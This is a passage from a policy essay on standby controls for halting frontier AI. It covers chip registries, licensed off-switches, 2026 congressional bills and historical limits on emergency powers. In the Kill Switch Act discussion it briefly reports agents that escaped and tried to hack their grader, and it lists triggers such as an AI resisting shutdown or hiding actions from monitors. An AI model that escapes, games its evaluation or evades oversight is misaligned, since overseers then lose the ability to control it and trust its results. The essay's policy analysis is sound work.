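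Nvidia replied publicly within days that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building them in would be a gift to hackers. Both sides had other motives, since Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and Nvidia wanted to keep selling its own. The regulator published no proof of a hidden switch, but it could raise the suspicion just by pointing to a proposal in Congress.

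Nvidia's more recent plan to require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use location software will probably make that suspicion harder to dispel among buyers who doubted the company's assurances in 2025. The requirement is public, though, unlike a hidden switch, and locating a chip is different from shutting it off.

The distrust extends from chips to pacing itself, which Chinese commentary in September 2026 described as a Cold War tactic. American companies were ahead when they began calling for slower development, so a rival could easily read the proposal as an attempt to lock in their lead. Friendly countries also have reason to be cautious. The June order cut off British and Chinese users of Fable alike for more than two weeks. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* connects American control over model releases with other countries' interest in AI they can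 rely on.

This matters because an international halt needs those countries to take part. A government that joined would have to reveal where its chips are, and might have to accept switches on them. If it expected the United States to use the information to enforce sanctions, or the switches to win a trade dispute, it could refuse to join or hide some of its chips. It could also buy chips from another supplier, and American switches would then cover a smaller share of the world's chips.

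In the invented example of option value, a halt had a 50 percent chance of success with standby controls and 10 percent without them. Suppose the 50 percent applies only if the other leading AI countries take part, and falls to 15 percent if they stay out. If they are equally likely to join or stay out, the average chance is 32.5 percent. The controls are then worth about 0.63 after upkeep instead of 1.5, which is less than the 0.76 lost to momentum, so they are not worth building. With momentum included, the other countries would have to be at least 58 percent likely to join for the controls to break even.

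Standby controls could be less valuable as an option if other governments think the controls are likely to be used for other ends, even if that never happens. The effect would depend on the control. A country could keep its own chip registry and open it to foreign inspectors without letting anyone shut its chips off. A shutoff switch controlled by Washington would be the hardest to accept. Plan A's switches, which either the United States or China could use, would be fairer, but each country could use them to threaten the other. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, either might use the switches for reasons unrelated to AI.

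### Whether a defined power would be safer

Supporters of standby controls can reply that refusing to build them would not take away the powers governments already have. In 2026, the US government withdrew two frontier models with a letter. A law written for this purpose could at least specify who may order a halt, what evidence they need and how long it can last. Amodei had argued for something similar days before the June order. According to Rozenshtein, he wanted the government to be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, along with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

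This is a good argument for a legal power to order a halt if the law replaces the improvised powers. If Congress passed a careful halt law but left export letters available, an administration in a hurry would probably use a letter instead. To address this, the Center for American Progress asks for the same safeguards whichever authority a president uses. Congress meant the 1977 act to restrain presidents too, but it became the basis for tariffs on most of the world.

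A clear statute can also strengthen a government's position in court. The appeals court majority in Anthropic's case wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks." Judges might say the same about a halt that a president ordered under a new AI law, even if they doubted the reasons for it.

The reply is much weaker as a defense of switches, because a switch would add to what officials can physically do. In February, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and then go to court. In June, it chose to comply, but the company itself turned the models off. A government with its own switch could stop the chips first and leave the company to sue afterward.

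In the earlier numerical example, a 5 percent chance of misuse, with a loss of 15, counted entirely against the controls. If existing powers already carry a 4 percent chance of the same loss, the controls add only 1 percentage point, and the expected loss from adding them is 0.15 instead of 0.75. A law that closed off the improvised routes might reduce the chance to 2 percent, for an expected gain of 0.30. But if the package included a switch that raised the chance to 10 percent, the expected loss would be 0.90. These percentages are invented, like the others, but they illustrate why a halt law and a switch should not go through Congress as a single proposal.

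## Whether legal and technical limits can keep the controls on standby

Supporters of standby controls usually answer worries about momentum, permanent halts and repurposing by proposing limits on who can use the controls and for how long. Each limit helps with only one or two of these worries, and some would also make a needed halt slower or less likely.

### Matching the limits to the worries

Requiring a vote of the legislature is the most direct check on momentum. A military draft needs the approval of both the president and Congress, and no draft has followed registration. The drawback is that waiting for a vote could make a needed halt less likely to succeed. In the invented example of option value, suppose that requiring a vote cut the momentum effect from 4 percentage points to 1. This would reduce the expected loss by 0.95 × 0.03 × 20 = 0.57, so the vote would be worth requiring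 if it lowered a needed halt's chance of success by up to 11.4 points. For someone who puts the chance of danger at 20 percent instead of 5, that limit falls to 2.4 points. People who think the danger is likely therefore have reason to oppose requiring a vote even if they trust Congress.

A compromise would let an official order a short halt immediately but end it automatically unless Congress voted to continue it.

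Expiry dates are meant to prevent a permanent halt, but their effect depends on what expires. An official can keep the power to issue a new order after the old one lapses, and a registry can stay on a government server after the law that created it expires. An expiry date on the order itself could help a great deal. At the earlier ratio, a mistaken one-year halt does about 2 units of harm, so a 90-day one does about 0.5. A 4-point rise in unneeded halts would then add about 0.02 units of expected harm instead of 0.76. That estimate excludes economic losses and assumes that the halt actually ends.

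To prevent repurposing, a law could forbid officials to use chip records for anything except planning or enforcing a halt. This limit works only if the people who hold the data obey it. It would be harder to break if the official who can order a halt didn't also keep the registry. That official would have to ask the registry's keeper for addresses and give a reason, which would leave a record for auditors. The keeper would have no power to stop anyone's chips.

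An independent register would go further by moving the records outside the president's control. Congress could give them to a body that reports to Congress, like the Government Accountability Office, or several countries could set up an international body to hold them. An international register might also reassure foreign governments, though the country hosting its servers could still seize them.

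Court review protects a company that officials have singled out, but only if the court rules quickly. Anthropic waited six months for Judge Lin's ruling on the February boycott. Making every halt apply to all frontier developers would also help. AI Futures argues that a government can't use a uniform limit on compute to punish one company, whereas judging each company's risks separately gives a malicious government more room to do so. But under a uniform rule, officials can't stop one dangerous model without stopping every frontier developer.

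None of these limits does much about entrenchment, which depends more on where officials set the thresholds and who may run a declared site.

### What the bills of 2026 would allow

Four proposals in Congress would let federal officials stop or block a frontier model, and none was law as of 4 December 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) the same day, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, who led the bill with him, has since revised it without him as a formal sponsor.

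*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The comparison doesn't cover expiry dates or court review, so a bill marked "not covered" in the table may still include them.

| Bill | Trigger | Who decides | Scope | Expiry | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
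| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed type of incident has occurred | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | One company's AI system, up to full shutdown | None, for the order or the law | Petition to the Secretary, then the federal appeals court in Washington |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary | One developer's work on a model, its release or its internal use | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, with unlimited renewals | Agency hearing; courts only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
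| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Release of that model | Not covered | Not covered |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A model seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce Secretary | Blocked releases and emergency halts | Not covered | Not covered |

The Kill Switch Act's trigger could be easy to meet. The Secretary must find that one of four listed incidents has already happened, but only one of them requires any harm, set at 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The other three are an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. OpenAI's escaped agents tried to hack the system that graded them, so an official looking for such an incident might soon find one.

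The bill excludes conduct during structured testing, and lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion covers agents that break out of a test. It also applies only to companies that offer the technology to others, so a model still in training may not be covered. The bill is therefore better suited to shutting down a misbehaving product than to halting frontier development.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the request, which would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. Companies that disobeyed an order could owe up to $20 million a day. The bill exempts the information companies submit from public-records requests but doesn't restrict what other agencies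 may do with it.

The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act on a forecast. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The Secretary would have to put the reasons for a final order in writing, publish the order with any necessary redactions, and send Congress a copy within three days, but Congress would not vote on the order.

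The timing of court review is the bill's main weakness. A company could challenge a provisional order in court only after the Secretary replaced it with a final one, unless the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic did, could begin and end without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it. However, the bill would normally give the company a chance to fix the problem first, and the Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

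Under the July text, no official, including the president, could also restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. But the clause covers only actions taken wholly or substantially for that reason, so an administration that said it was protecting military secrets or securing its suppliers could argue that the clause didn't apply. The government gave reasons of that sort in both of its disputes with Anthropic in 2026.

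A clause like this can also prevent a justified halt. When an Anthropic draft bill leaked in October, Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. This objection is reasonable if the new procedure is weak, but any law that removes improvised powers will make some interventions harder.

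The FRONTIER Act would do little to separate record-keeping from the halt power. It would create a public registry of large frontier developers that shows the Commerce Department who owns them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The chip registry that the Institute for Progress wants would sit in the same department. One cabinet secretary could then oversee both registries and hold the power to stop development. The halt power might not apply to the government's own AI programs, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

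The SAFE AI Act draft is the only one of these proposals that deals directly with pacing. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies. But Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency halt power would start almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. In the meantime, the Secretary could stop development without most of the testing meant to show when stopping is justified. The option-value argument supports putting the testing in place first.

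### Stop orders and renewable licenses

The Kill Switch Act lets a model keep running until someone orders otherwise, but the MONITOR Act requires approval before a new model is released. If officials do nothing, the MONITOR Act blocks new models, though existing ones remain on sale.

Engineers designing a switch for AI chips must choose whether the chips run or stop by default. A stop order leaves chips running until someone acts, while a renewable operating license stops them unless someone keeps approving their use. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid license. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that versions of the technology already existed, but that the think tank thought they needed to be much harder to circumvent. Countries with access to advanced chips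 would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every such chip.

The most detailed design is *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025). Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block would control some operation that the chip can't do without, such as routing data, and would work as follows:

1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authorizer.
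2. The authorizer signs the number with a secret key and returns the result as a license.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

A thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

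Petrie chose a renewable license because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. That reasoning holds for smuggled chips, but not for chips in a declared American data center, where officials can deliver an order to the owner or have the power company cut the supply. The license is therefore most useful for chips that a registry has failed to track.

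Its main disadvantage is that the chips stop if nobody acts. Petrie's calculations assume two licenses per block per day, so a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need two billion licenses a day. Software would have to issue them, and on an ordinary day officials would approve the chips' use just by leaving the software running. But if the software failed, the agency lost its funding or two departments disagreed about who controlled the keys, the chips would stop even though nobody had decided that AI was dangerous. Petrie suggests making licenses last for days so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection, with satellites or couriers as a backup. The federal government's shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days, so Congress would have to exempt the staff needed to keep issuing licenses.

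A renewable license is therefore not neutral even if every official behaves well, because it creates the risk that an accident or deadlock will cause an unneeded halt. A short accidental halt might do little lasting harm to AI development, but it could be serious for hospitals and banks that depended on the chips. A longer license makes accidental halts less likely, but it also delays a deliberate halt, because chips keep running until their allowances run out.

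Stopping by default can be sensible when a mistaken stop does little harm. Axios reported that OpenAI's staff must pause an AI agent's activity after a serious alert unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI can absorb the loss from a mistaken pause and restart the agent itself, while an owner whose chips need a government license can't do either.

Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can issue a license, so that stealing one key isn't enough. But the more approvals a chip needs to keep running, the fewer refusals it takes to stop it. Suppose five bodies hold keys, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing for reasons unrelated to danger. If all five must approve, the chance of an unneeded halt is 41 percent. If any three are enough, it falls to 0.9 percent. If one is enough, an unneeded halt is almost impossible,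 but a thief needs only one key. Requiring three of five is a reasonable compromise, unless the same political pressure reaches all five bodies.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A as letting either China or the United States stop the chips alone. If each government independently had a 4 percent chance of ordering an unneeded halt, the chance that at least one did so would be 7.8 percent. That is just under the 7.9-point rise that would cancel the controls' value in the invented example. If both had to agree, the chance would be 0.16 percent.

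Requiring both governments to approve a halt would defeat the purpose, because a government that was breaking the agreement would refuse. A safer version might make every halt apply equally to both countries' chips and end after a few weeks unless both governments extended it. A government that wanted to hurt its rival would then have to stop its own AI work too. The essay does not specify whether either government could stop only the other's chips.

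Renewable licenses are also hard to repeal. In Petrie's design, the manufacturer permanently embeds the signature-checking key in the chip. The usage allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the authorizer can't issue one last license that works forever. After a repeal, someone would have to keep issuing licenses for as long as the chips were in use, or publish the secret signing keys so that owners could issue their own.

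Publishing the keys would at least make a real expiry date possible. Trustees could hold copies, with a legal duty to publish them on a fixed date unless Congress voted to keep the system. If Congress did nothing, the chips would then run freely instead of stopping. Petrie also suggests including some blocks that use other kinds of secrets, and the trustees would have to release those secrets as well. Once the keys were public, nobody could restore the control on existing chips, so a government that still saw a danger would need another way to enforce a halt.

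### How four earlier limits held up

Four American laws show how expiry dates, purpose limits and outright bans have worked in practice. Like the earlier cases of standby powers, they show how limits fail but not how often.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI obtain business records with the approval of a secret court. The section was first due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it, sometimes for only a few weeks at a time. The law also limited the FBI to records relevant to an authorized investigation. In 2006, the court accepted that nearly all Americans' phone records could be relevant, and the National Security Agency collected them in bulk.

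The public learned of this only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized the program. Section 215 expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress restored it with a ban on bulk collection. It expired again in March 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal, and Congress did not revive it in the years immediately after.

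The expiry date eventually forced a change, but mainly after the public learned from the leak what was being extended. An expiry date on a chip registry would work better if the registry's keeper had to publish, before each renewal vote, how often officials had used the records and for what.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 has a weaker expiry date. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. Presidents of both parties have renewed the Iran emergency of November 1979 for more than four decades, and by 2025 more than 40 emergencies were in force. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in 1983, so Congress had to change the law to let the president veto its decision. In 2019, Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican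 border, and Trump vetoed both resolutions.

The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary renew a halt every 90 days in much the same way. The limit is stronger than an annual notice because the Secretary would have to make a new written finding each time, which a company could challenge in court. But the Secretary who ordered the halt would still decide whether to continue it. If Congress had to approve any renewal after the first, the Secretary could not keep extending the halt alone.

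The 1940 census is a warning that governments can lift legal limits on how they use data. Federal law required the government to keep Americans' answers confidential, but Congress suspended that protection in March 1942 through the Second War Powers Act. The Census Bureau gave the military tables showing how many Japanese Americans lived in small areas, which helped the military remove them from the West Coast. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found in 2007 that in 1943 the bureau had also given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

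The tables did harm even though they contained no names. Keeping individual chip records confidential and publishing only totals is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seemed when the concern was competition. A county total could identify the only data center there, though a national total reveals little. The case also shows that a later law can remove a purpose limit in an emergency, when officials are most likely to want the records. A separate keeper wouldn't prevent that, because the same law could order the keeper to hand them over.

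The 1986 ban on a federal gun registry has held up better. The Firearm Owners Protection Act prohibits federal officials from making rules to set up a registry of guns or their owners. The ban excludes machine guns and a few other weapons, which owners already had to register. Licensed dealers keep the sales records themselves. When police recover a gun, the federal firearms agency traces it by contacting the manufacturer and then the dealers.

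The ban has weakened somewhat. Dealers who close must send their records to the agency, which has scanned hundreds of millions of them but keeps them in a form that staff can't search by owner's name. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office found that the agency had broken a related restriction on centralizing records in two of its data systems, and the agency deleted the data in question. But 40 years after the ban, the federal government still has no searchable list of ordinary gun owners.

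The ban probably held partly because it stops officials from creating a list, rather than trusting them not to misuse one. It probably also helped that gun owners have a powerful lobby that watches for violations, and that auditors can check a database more easily than an official's motives. Purpose limits on phone and census records had none of these advantages, because the government already held the data or could demand it, and the people affected often didn't know how officials were using it.

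A ban of this kind would forbid a chip registry, so it can't protect one from misuse. But Congress could use such a ban to keep officials from expanding a registry, by prohibiting them from adding the names of people who rent chips and from requiring a remote switch or renewable license on chips in the United States. Large AI companies would have the money and motive to watch for violations, but smaller chip owners would need someone to do this for them.

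Congress could repeal such a ban in a crisis, as it suspended census confidentiality in 1942. But officials would then need time to build a database of users and put switches on chips that people already owned, which would give courts and voters a chance to object. This work would also bring back the delay that standby controls are meant to avoid. The delay would matter less for a short halt inside the United States than for one that depended on reaching chips in unknown places.
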